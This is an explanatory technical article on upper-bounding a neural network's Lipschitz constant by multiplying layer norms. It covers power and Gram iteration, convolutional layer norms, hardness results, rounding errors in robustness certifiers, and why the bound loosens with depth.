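# Bounding a neural network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying layer norms, and ways to tighten the bound

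## What is the layer-product bound?

The Lipschitz constant of a function f measures how much f can magnify a change in its input. It is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y. For example, 3x has Lipschitz constant 3 and |x| has constant 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line because its slope grows without limit.

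A neural network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. Researchers study it largely because of adversarial examples, which are small, well-chosen changes to an input, such as an image, that make a classifier change its answer. If the constant is provably small, a small change to the input can only change the output slightly. Computing the constant exactly is intractable in general, but an upper bound is easy to compute. Each weight matrix has a largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and the product of these factors is the layer-product bound, P.

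### Norms, singular vectors and gates

A feedforward network with m layers alternates affine and activation steps. The i-th affine step multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_i and adds a bias vector b_i. An activation step then applies a fixed function of one variable to every coordinate, most commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. No activation follows the last matrix, W_m.

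The operator norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length. Its value depends on how we measure length. For Euclidean length, it is called the spectral norm and equals the largest singular value of W. Geometrically, W maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one), and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. For example, the matrix diag(2, 1/2) maps the unit circle to an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 1/2, so its spectral norm is 2.

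Singular vectors give the input and output directions that go with each singular value. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1/2, 0) has the same singular values as diag(2, 1/2), but the input it stretches most is (0, 1), which it maps to (2, 0). Its leading right singular vector is therefore the input direction (0, 1), and its leading left singular vector is the output direction (1, 0). These two directions can differ, which is a large part of why P becomes loose in deep networks.

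The gate matrix D_i is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of layer i's ReLUs at a given network input. A ReLU has slope 1 if the number it receives is positive and slope 0 if that number is negative. For example, if a layer of two ReLUs receives (3, −1), it outputs (3, 0), and its gate matrix is diag(1, 0). The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, so a gate matrix never has norm above 1.

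### Two derivations

The shorter derivation treats the network as a chain of functions. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has Lipschitz constant L_g. Then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − y‖,

so the constant of the composition is at most the product of the two constants. An affine step has Lipschitz constant ‖W_i‖, since the bias cancels when one subtracts two outputs. The ReLU has constant 1. Applying the rule along the whole network gives

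L ≤ P = ‖W_m‖ × ‖W_(m−1)‖ × ... × ‖W_1‖.

The argument works for any activation whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For other activations, the product must also include their constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) list these constants in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* as 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They also correct Scaman and Virmaux (2018), who gave the sigmoid's constant as 1 in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, because any number above the true constant does, but it makes the bound four times looser for every sigmoid layer. A network with twelve GELU layers needs an extra factor of 1.13 to the twelfth power, about 4.3, and without it the product of weight norms is no longer a proven bound.

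The longer derivation goes through the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. By Rademacher's theorem, a classical result of analysis, a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian at almost every point. The Lipschitz constant is then the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over all such points. For a ReLU network the chain rule gives

J(x) = W_m D_(m−1)(x) W_(m−1) ... D_1(x) W_1.

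The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and each gate matrix has norm at most 1, so the bound is again P.

A ReLU has no derivative at zero, and the value that software assigns there can make a network's computed derivative wrong. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and returns a derivative of 2 at x = 0. They proved that almost every choice of weights avoids this problem. The layer-product bound holds regardless, because the ReLU layer's derivative has norm at most 1 whenever the slope assigned at zero is between 0 and 1.

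### Setting the gates free

The Jacobian formula is exact, and so it lets one see where P gives something away. In the formula the gates depend on the input x, and they depend on it jointly: the same x sets every gate in the network. Suppose one drops that requirement and lets each gate take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The largest norm that results is the free-gate maximum,

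K = max ‖W_m D_(m−1) W_(m−1) ... D_1 W_1‖.

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use this quantity to organise the known bounds. Every true Jacobian is among the candidates, so L ≤ K. Splitting the norm of the product into a product of norms gives K ≤ P. The chain is therefore

L ≤ K ≤ P,

and two small networks show that either inequality can be strict while the other is an equality.

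The two-layer case of the alternating network has W_1 = diag(2, 1/2) and W_2 = diag(1/2, 2), with zero biases and a ReLU layer between them. Each matrix has norm 2, so P = 4. But W_2 D_1 W_1 = D_1 for any choice of gates, so K = 1. The true constant is also 1, since the network returns positive inputs unchanged. P is larger because W_1 doubles the first coordinate and W_2 doubles the second, but P multiplies the two factors as if both matrices could double the length of the same vector.

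The bound is loose for a different reason on the identity network, which writes x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Here W_1 is the column (1, −1) and W_2 is the row (1, −1). Each has norm √2, so P = 2. With free gates d_1 and d_2, the product W_2 D_1 W_1 equals d_1 + d_2, which reaches 2 when both gates are open, so K = 2 as well. But every nonzero x is either positive or negative and therefore opens exactly one gate, so L = 1.

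K would often be a much tighter bound than P, but it is hard to compute. It is enough to try gates equal to 0 or 1, because with all the other gates fixed, the norm is a convex function of the remaining gate, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. That still leaves two options per hidden neuron, so a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons has 2^60 combinations, about a billion billion. Pintore and Després remark that direct calculation is infeasible in many reasonable cases.

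### From chains of layers to computation graphs

Scaman and Virmaux trace the product bound for neural networks to Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. That version applies to a plain chain of layers. Scaman and Virmaux extended it to any function that a program can evaluate as a sequence of simple operations, and called the extension AutoLip.

AutoLip makes one forward pass through the operations and computes an upper bound on each intermediate result's Lipschitz constant as a function of the input. The input's bound is 1. For every later operation, AutoLip multiplies each argument's bound by the largest possible size of the operation's derivative with respect to that argument, then adds up the products. It keeps quantities that do not depend on the input at their fixed values. Otherwise even a matrix multiplication would be a product of two freely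 varying quantities, which has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Their worked example is the function

f(x) = ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|,

with ω a positive constant. The term x/2 gets 1/2, and sin x gets 1. The difference x/2 − ω sin x gets 1/2 + ω, and taking the absolute value leaves that unchanged. The function ln(1 + e^u) has slope below 1, so the logarithmic term gets 1/2. The total is 1 + ω. In this case the answer is exact: at x = π, 3π, 5π and so on, the absolute-value term has slope 1/2 + ω, while the slope of the logarithmic term creeps up towards 1/2 as x grows.

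AutoLip usually overestimates the Lipschitz constant because it adds and multiplies worst cases without checking whether they occur at the same input or cancel. For example, if x − x is computed as two separate branches, AutoLip returns 2, even though the function is zero everywhere. For a plain chain of layers with 1-Lipschitz activations, AutoLip only multiplies the layer norms, so it returns P.

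For general graphs, Luo and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constants of the modules along each path from input to output, then sum these products over all paths to get a bound. They present this bound as new and say Scaman and Virmaux's earlier work covers only sequential networks. They seem to overlook that the recursion in Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip algorithm already expands into a sum over paths.

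### Why not compute the constant itself?

Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network is below a given number is NP-hard. An algorithm that always did this in polynomial time would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible (the conjecture P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, not the product).

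The reduction uses a network with n inputs and n ReLUs whose output is the sum of the ReLUs. Its gradient at an input is the sum of the rows of W_1 whose ReLUs are active. If the rows are linearly independent, every combination of active and inactive ReLUs occurs at some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that is a sum of a subset of the rows. With rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the candidates are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and their sum (0, 1). The longest is (−1, 1), so the constant is √2. With n rows there are 2^n subsets. The squared length is a convex quadratic function of the gates, and maximizing such functions over a hypercube is a standard NP-hard problem. Because every gate pattern occurs in these networks, L and K are equal, so computing K is also NP-hard.

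Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the two-layer result from Euclidean length to every p-norm. They also identified easier cases. For a network with d inputs and m layers of width at most n, listing all the linear regions takes time roughly n^((m−1)d), which is feasible when d is very small. For input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, the Lipschitz constant for the 1-norm can be computed in polynomial time.

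Jordan and Dimakis showed that approximating the Lipschitz constant within a guaranteed factor is also hard, but under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3-SAT in time that grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of variables. If it holds, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant for the 1-norm or the ∞-norm within a factor of order d^(1−c), for any c > 0. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

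The theorem still holds, because its proof does not use the hypothesis. The proof starts from the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. The network has one input and one neuron per vertex. Each neuron switches on only when its own vertex's input is close to +1 and the inputs of all neighbouring vertices are close to −1, so the neurons of two neighbours can never be on together. Each neuron that is on adds at most 1 to the norm of the gradient, and some input reaches the resulting maximum, so the largest gradient norm equals the size of the largest independent set. Jordan and Dimakis support the difficulty of approximating that size by citing a 2007 theorem of David Zuckerman, which assumes only P ≠ NP.

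The factor d^(1−c) is correct if d is the number of inputs. The paper's discussion refers to the encoding size of the network, but the construction has one input per vertex and a number of weights proportional to the number of edges. A dense graph on d vertices has on the order of d² edges, so the factor would be closer to the square root of the total network size.

Froese and colleagues restate the hardness of approximation as NP-hardness and prove a more extreme form. For networks with three or more layers, it is NP-hard even to tell whether the network computes the zero function, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any multiplicative factor unless P = NP. This argument relies on the special case L = 0. Jordan and Dimakis's version is still useful because their networks never have L = 0, since every graph with at least one vertex has an independent set of size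 at least 1.

Some finer claims about running time do lose their support without the hypothesis. In a version dated September 2026, the month before the refutation, Froese and colleagues used the hypothesis to argue that listing all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method. Their evidence against algorithms whose running time is a fixed-degree polynomial multiplied by some function of d depends instead on a separate conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that conjecture, but the conjecture could hold without it, so the refutation doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true.

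Computing the exact constant is hard in the worst case, but it may be manageable for a particular small network. Jordan and Dimakis computed exact constants with mixed-integer programming, a general method for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, computing the exact constant over a small region of inputs took 69 seconds on average. The layer product, after a conversion between norms, took less than a millisecond to compute and was about three times the exact constant. They thought their exact method was unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers.

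## How is a layer's norm computed, and is the result a guarantee?

The layer-product bound uses the norm of each weight matrix, which is its largest singular value. For large matrices, software usually approximates this value iteratively. The product is still a proven bound on L as long as every layer's approximation is at least the true norm. If even one is too low, the product may fall below L, so it is no longer a proven bound.

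### Power iteration

The usual method is power iteration, which searches for the input direction that a matrix W stretches most. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) still name it as the efficient way to compute P. The method starts from a random vector v, then repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv and rescales it to length 1. The estimate of the norm is ‖Wv‖.

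To see why this works, write the starting vector as a combination of W's right singular vectors, with coefficients c_1, c_2 and so on. Each repetition multiplies c_i by σ_i², where σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ ... are the singular values. The first coefficient grows fastest, so v turns towards the leading right singular vector. After k repetitions the square of the estimate is

(c_1² σ_1^(4k+2) + c_2² σ_2^(4k+2) + ...) / (c_1² σ_1^(4k) + c_2² σ_2^(4k) + ...).

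This is a weighted average of the squared singular values, so it can never exceed σ_1². Power iteration therefore approaches the norm from below.

For the matrix diag(2, 1) and starting vector (1, 1), the successive directions are (1, 1), (4, 1) and (16, 1), and the estimates are 1.58, 1.955 and 1.997, approaching the true norm of 2. In the long run, each repetition multiplies the error by (σ_2/σ_1)⁴, which is 1/16 here. If σ_2 is 99% of σ_1, a repetition removes only about 4% of the error, so each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 57 repetitions.

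Power iteration can also give the wrong norm if it starts from a bad vector. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate for diag(2, 1) stays at 1 instead of reaching the true norm of 2, because the starting vector has no component in the leading direction. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, give this as one reason why power iteration is unsuitable for a verified program. A random starting vector almost never lacks that component entirely, but the component can be small enough to slow convergence.

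Stopping rules don't guarantee that the estimate is close to the true norm. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (Runkel, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a common rule that stops when WᵀWv is close to s²v, where s is the current estimate. This only shows that s is close to some singular value, which may not be the largest. In the example started at (0, 1), the two vectors are equal, but s is half the true norm.

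Power iteration never needs the entries of W, only a way to compute WᵀWv. Scaman and Virmaux showed how to get this product from automatic differentiation. For an affine layer f(x) = Wx + b, define

g(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(0)‖².

Subtracting f(0) removes the bias, so g(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(0)‖² = ½ ‖Wx‖², whose gradient is WᵀWx. A program can therefore run the layer forwards, differentiate g, rescale the result and repeat. This is useful for convolutions, whose matrices are usually too large to write out.

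The weights change at every training step, so the norm has to be recomputed each time. Runkel and colleagues note that this multiplies the training time by almost the number of repetitions. The usual shortcut is to start from the vector found at the previous step, which is normally still close to the leading direction. This requires storing a vector as large as the layer's input.

Small underestimates compound over many layers. In a network of twenty layers, each with matrix diag(2, 1) and with ReLUs between them, positive inputs keep every ReLU active, so L = 2^20. If each layer's norm is estimated as 1.955 instead of 2, the product is only 64% of L. A robustness certificate divides the classifier's lead for its chosen class by the bound to get a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiably robust networks, points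 out that an underestimated constant inflates this distance. In the example, it would be 57% too large. In most trained networks, P is so far above L that a slightly low product probably still exceeds L, but this is not guaranteed.

### Gram iteration

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, rather than multiplying a vector by WᵀW. The method starts with G_0 = W and computes G_(k+1) = G_kᵀG_k. The bound after k steps is the 2^k-th root of the Frobenius norm of G_k, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

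The proof that this is an upper bound uses two facts. First, the singular values of GᵀG are the squares of those of G, so each step squares the spectral norm and ‖G_k‖ = ‖W‖^(2^k). Second, the squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least the square of the largest one. Together these give

‖W‖ = ‖G_k‖^(1/2^k) ≤ ‖G_k‖_F^(1/2^k).

The inequality holds at every k, so stopping at any step still gives a valid bound. For diag(2, 1), the Frobenius norm gives 2.236, one Gram step gives 2.031 and two steps give 2.001.

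One can also calculate in advance how large the excess could be. A matrix of rank r has a Frobenius norm at most √r times its spectral norm, so after k steps the bound is at most r^(1/2^(k+1)) times the true norm. For rank 1,000 and ten steps, the bound is at most 0.34% above the true norm.

When σ_1 is clearly larger than σ_2, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. Delattre and colleagues state this fast rate for every matrix, but it does not hold when the largest singular values are equal. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the successive bounds are 1.414, 1.189 and 1.091, so the excess over the true norm of 1 roughly halves each time. Layers that training has made nearly orthogonal are close to this case, since all their singular values are near 1. The upper bound remains valid for them but tightens more slowly.

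Delattre and colleagues compared Gram iteration with power iteration on 100 random matrices of size 2000 × 1000. Gram iteration converged to numerical precision in fewer than 15 steps every time. Power iteration needed at least 90 steps, and up to 5,000 in some runs, and its estimates were too low throughout.

A Gram step takes more computation than a power iteration step because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. Repeated squaring can also overflow double precision, since ten squarings turn a singular value of 2 into 2^1024. Implementations therefore divide by the Frobenius norm at each step and undo the scaling at the end.

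Simple formulas also give upper bounds, but they are much looser. Two examples are the Frobenius norm of W itself and the square root of the product of W's largest absolute row sum and largest absolute column sum. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that these formulas overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16 in his networks. Over all the layers, that inflated the product by a factor of 10^4 to 10^10.

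### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over an image. If the image has n × n pixels and c_in channels, and the output has c_out channels, the layer is a linear map whose matrix has c_out n² rows and c_in n² columns. With 64 channels in and out and a 56 × 56 image, the matrix is 200,704 × 200,704. The matrix depends on the image size, the stride (how far the kernel moves between outputs) and the padding (the values used beyond the image's edge), so a kernel by itself has no single operator norm.

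A common shortcut is to reshape a k × k kernel into a matrix with c_out rows and c_in k² columns and use that matrix's norm as the layer's norm. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025), a paper on the singular values of convolutions, classes this as an approximation and attributes it to Yoshida and Miyato. The reshaped matrix maps one patch of the image to one output pixel, so its norm ignores the overlap between patches. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel of ones becomes a row of nine ones, which has norm 3. But with wrap-around padding, the layer makes an image of constant brightness nine times as bright, and its operator norm is exactly 9.

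For stride 1, the true norm always lies between the reshaped norm and k times the reshaped norm. The lower limit holds because an image can contain the patch that the reshaped matrix stretches most and be black everywhere else. The upper limit holds because each pixel belongs to at most k² patches, so the squared lengths of the patches add up to at most k² times the squared length of the image. The reshaped norm is often too low, but multiplying it by k gives a valid upper bound.

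With circular padding, which treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours, one can compute the norm exactly. A single-channel convolution then only rescales and shifts a wave pattern. The rescaling factors are the singular values, and they equal the absolute values of the kernel's discrete Fourier transform. For example, a one-dimensional filter that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour has norm 2 on a ring of four pixels and √3, about 1.732, on a ring of three.

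With several channels, each frequency has a small c_out × c_in matrix instead of a single factor, and the layer's norm is the largest of these matrices' norms. In the example with 56 × 56 images, 3,136 matrices of size 64 × 64 replace one matrix with 200,704 rows. In 2019, Sedghi, Gupta and Long proposed computing a full singular value decomposition of each small matrix. Delattre and colleagues instead run Gram iteration on all the small matrices in parallel.

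Most image networks pad with zeros, and the circular result can be too low for them. With three pixels and zero padding, the difference filter maps (x_1, x_2, x_3) to (x_1, x_2 − x_1, x_3 − x_2). The norm of this map is 1.802, above the circular value of 1.732.

Runkel and colleagues fix this by applying the Fourier formula to a slightly larger image. The layer's output can be computed by surrounding the image with enough zeros that nothing wraps around, applying the circular convolution, and cropping the result. Adding zeros leaves the image's Euclidean norm unchanged and cropping cannot increase it, so the circular convolution's norm at the larger size is an upper bound on the layer's norm. For the three-pixel image, adding one zero on each side gives a bound of 1.902. Their theorem covers depthwise convolutions, in which each channel has its own kernel, but the argument also works for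 ordinary convolutions.

A convolution with a larger stride gives the stride-1 output with some pixels dropped, so the stride-1 norm is still a valid bound, though possibly a loose one. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that, on 100 random filters, two methods that are exact for circular padding had large errors with other paddings, and that these errors grew with the number of channels. One of the methods assumes stride 1, and its errors were even larger at stride 2.

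Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, run Gram iteration on the kernel. They correlate the kernel with itself at each step, then add up the absolute values and take the root. After one step, the difference filter (1, −1) becomes (−1, 2, −1), whose absolute values add up to 4, and the square root gives the bound 2. The method doesn't use the image size, so its bound holds for every size but is slightly loose for small images. In tests on 32 × 32 images with up to 32 channels, where they could compute the true norm, it was the most accurate method, while power iteration's estimate was still below the true norm after 100 repetitions.

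The same paper gives a correction factor for extending a circular norm to a larger image or to zero padding. The factor is (1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t), where t counts the Gram iterates starting from the original matrix and α is 2^t ⌊k/2⌋ divided by the image width. This α seems to be a mistake, because the sampling theorem used in the proof requires one twice as large. The printed factor can therefore give a bound that is too low. For example, the outer product of (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3) with itself is a 3 × 3 kernel whose circular norm is 1 on a 3 × 3 image and 25/9, about 2.78, on a 6 × 6 image. With t = 1, the printed formula bounds the second norm by only √3, about 1.73. The error is small on large images. For a 3 × 3 kernel, t = 5 and 224 × 224 pixels, the factor should be 1.011 instead of 1.005.

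Faster bounds for convolutions can be very loose over a whole network. Delattre and colleagues computed bounds for several standard image classifiers and divided each by the bound from 100 repetitions of power iteration with zero padding. The table gives these ratios, with running times in brackets.

| Network | Fourier and Gram iteration | Fourier and full decomposition | Smallest of four reshaped norms | Closed formula |
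|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 (0.10 s) | 1.14 (525 s) | 23.9 (0.47 s) | 4.9 × 10^9 (0.03 s) |
| ResNet18 | 1.47 (0.04 s) | 1.47 (185 s) | 87.9 (0.50 s) | 3.0 × 10^10 (0.04 s) |
| ResNet152 | 1.92 (0.26 s) | 1.92 (725 s) | 8.4 × 10^4 (2.05 s) | 2.9 × 10^96 (0.12 s) |

VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, so a ratio of 23.9 is an excess of only about 28% per layer. The methods in the two Fourier columns assume circular padding, but these networks use zero padding. This mismatch is part of the reason their ratios are above 1, and it also means their results are not guaranteed bounds for these networks. The method with four reshaped norms is based on a valid upper bound, but the implementation computes the norms by power iteration, so its result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. For one layer of ResNet18 it returned 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05.

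### Rounding in the computation of the bound

The proof for Gram iteration assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding can push the result below the true norm. Suppose a program runs one Gram step on diag(2, 1), which gives diag(4, 1), with Frobenius norm 4.123. Dividing by that norm gives diag(0.970, 0.243). If the program truncates these entries to one decimal place, it gets diag(0.9, 0.2), with Frobenius norm 0.922. Undoing the scaling gives √(4.123 × 0.922) = 1.950, which is less than the true norm of 2.

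The bound becomes valid again if we add back the norm of the part the program cut off, diag(0.070, 0.043), which has Frobenius norm 0.082. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so the corrected bound is √(4.123 × (0.922 + 0.082)) = 2.035.

Tobler and colleagues found that mistakes of this kind are exploitable in practice. They examined a published certifier by Leino and colleagues that estimates layer norms by power iteration. Its code added 10^−9 to a vector's length before rescaling the vector, to avoid dividing by zero, and this made the estimates too low for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those of the last. This leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified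 and robust to changes of length 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, they found a change within that length that altered the classifier's answer.

They also found a failure caused by rounding alone. For a network with weights of about ±10^−38, the code returned a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and certified every output against changes of any size. A third flaw was that the final check certified any output whose entries were all equal.

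Their own certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that code meets its specification. It runs Gram iteration in exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts the entries of each rescaled matrix to 16 decimal places and adds back the error as above. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. That average is never below √x, so stopping after any step still gives an upper bound. The proof takes a few standard facts as axioms, including the two behind the Gram inequality.

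For the network with tiny weights, this certifier returns a valid but extremely loose bound of about 7 × 10^−12, while the true constant is about 2 × 10^−38. On ordinary networks, the guarantee loosens the bound very little. For a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images, against 95.76% for the unverified code. However, computing with exact fractions is slow. The norms took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for a classifier of small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, whose inputs have 3,072 coordinates.

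Murray made the computation much faster by running the matrix products in ordinary double precision and bounding their rounding error. Standard error analysis limits the error in a computed GᵀG to about p × 10^−16 times the squared Frobenius norm of G, where p is the number of terms in each dot product, plus a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. The program adds this limit to the truncation error and does the remaining calculations in exact fractions. It also works with whichever of WᵀW and WWᵀ is smaller. Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network then took 19.5 seconds, and the norms for the three image classifiers agreed with the exact-fraction results to within a few parts in 10^11. Murray checked the proof in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that runs the method is not verified.

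### Rounding in the network itself

Even a correct bound on L applies only to a network that computes in exact arithmetic. A deployed network rounds at every operation. Rounding can make its outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are, so strictly speaking the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant.

Murray tested whether the layer product overestimates the Lipschitz constant by enough to compensate for this effect. He searched for pairs of inputs that the verified Dafny certifier declares safe but that the network, running in 32-bit arithmetic, classifies differently. For normally trained networks, he found such pairs only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, far too small to matter in practice. He found none among the test images at the usual distances.

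An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and biases don't affect the layer norms. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding the large numbers loses the small differences between classes. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of them he found a nearby image that the network classified differently. With similar changes, he found 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The search was incomplete, so the true counts may be higher.

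Increasing the Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because the rounding error doesn't shrink with the distance between inputs. Murray's method keeps the exact-arithmetic constant and computes a separate limit E on how far rounding can move the difference between two outputs. It certifies an input against changes of length ε only if the leading class is ahead of every other class by more than the sum of E and the constant times ε. The program also checks that no number can overflow. This method rejected all the false certificates he had found.

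The share of certified images fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for the digit classifier and from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR-10. The limit E grows with the size of the numbers inside the network, which the basic method bounds by multiplying the input's length by the layer norms. A loose layer product therefore increases E as well as loosening the Lipschitz bound, and the increase in E is larger for long input vectors such as CIFAR-10 images. Running the network once in double precision and measuring the actual sizes raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%.

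Murray's certifier covers networks of dense layers with ReLUs, and it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. He expects skip connections and normalization layers to need additional error terms. *Lipschitz Thinking* raises a related concern about LipNeXt, a recent design for very large certified networks that uses reduced precision during training so that controlling its layers' norms takes less computation. LipNeXt's constant is valid only if the arithmetic is accurate enough throughout training, so checking the final certification step is not sufficient.

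## Why does the gap to the true constant grow with depth?

The layer-product bound P assumes that every layer stretches a change in its input by the layer's full operator norm. If each layer achieves only 90% of its norm, ten layers achieve 0.9^10 of P, about 35%, so P is 2.9 times too large. With 50 layers it is 194 times too large, and with 100 layers about 37,600 times. A small constant loss per layer therefore makes the overestimate grow exponentially with depth.

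### Three sources of excess

One source is misalignment, where the output direction that a layer stretches most differs from the input direction that the next layer stretches most. For matrices of rank 1 the loss has an exact formula. Such a matrix stretches one input direction, sends it to one output direction, and maps everything perpendicular to that input direction to zero. If W_1 has norm s_1, W_2 has norm s_2, and θ is the angle between W_1's output direction and W_2's input direction, then

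‖W_2 W_1‖ = s_1 s_2 |cos θ|.

The product of the layer norms, P, leaves out the cosine of the angle between one layer's main output direction and the next layer's main input direction. For two rank-one matrices, P is twice the true norm when that angle is 60 degrees. If the two directions are random in 1,000 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.03 in absolute value, which makes P about 30 times the true norm. The gap is usually smaller for matrices of higher rank, because their other singular directions also carry some of the signal.

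Inactive neurons also add to the gap. If half of a layer's neurons are inactive and a change affects all the layer's neurons about equally, the gates remove about half of the change's squared length, leaving about 71% of its length. P doesn't include this loss, because a gate matrix has norm 1 as long as at least one neuron is active.

The rest of the gap comes from activation patterns that no input produces. The free-gate maximum K allows every gate to be open, which avoids the loss from inactive neurons, even if no input opens them all. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) states that the true constant is the largest norm over the patterns that occur.

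In the chain L ≤ K ≤ P, misalignment mostly accounts for the gap between K and P. Inactive neurons usually contribute to the gap between L and K, because a different gate pattern would have kept them open. One exception is the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where W_1 is the column (1, 1) and W_2 is the row (1, −1), so P = 2. The slope is 0 with both gates open and has size 1 with one gate closed. Closing one gate therefore gives the steepest slope even when the gates can be chosen freely, so K = L = 1.

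### The alternating network

The alternating network shows the effect of misalignment alone. Its two-layer case, described earlier, has P = 4, but its true constant is 1 because the second matrix undoes the first. A deeper version repeats the pair diag(2, 1/2) and diag(1/2, 2), so it has an even number of layers, m, and P = 2^m.

For m = 4, an input (a, b) with both coordinates positive becomes (2a, b/2), then (a, b), then (2a, b/2), then (a, b) again. A negative coordinate becomes zero at the first ReLU and stays zero. The network therefore computes (ReLU(a), ReLU(b)), the same function as with two layers. Its Lipschitz constant is still 1, but P is now 16.

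The same holds at any even depth. Diagonal matrices can be multiplied in any order, so the weight matrices cancel in pairs and the Jacobian is the product of the gate matrices. Its norm is at most 1 and equals 1 when both inputs are positive, so L = K = 1. With 20 layers, P is 1,048,576.

The excess comes entirely from the choice of weights. If every matrix were the identity, the network would compute the same function and P would be 1.

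### Random networks

In a network with random weights, misalignment and inactive neurons both contribute a fixed factor per layer. He initialization, a common choice for the start of training, gives an n × n weight matrix independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 2/n. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Zhou and Schoellig, 2019) applies a theorem of random matrix theory to the layer product. The theorem implies that a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has expected norm at most σ times the sum of the square roots of its two dimensions. For the square matrix, this bound is 2√2, about 2.83, and the norm tends to that value as n grows. Ten such layers have P ≈ (2√2)^10 = 32,768.

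A typical vector grows much less. Each of the n coordinates of Wx has variance 2‖x‖²/n, so Wx is about √2 times as long as x. The ReLUs then set about half the coordinates to zero, which brings the length back to about ‖x‖. A small change in the input also keeps about the same length, because about half the ReLUs are active. The factor 2√2 is therefore the product of 2 from misalignment and √2 from inactive neurons. Over ten layers, each followed by ReLUs, these factors multiply to 1,024 and 32. Activating every ReLU would recover the factor of 32, so K is at least about 32 for this network.

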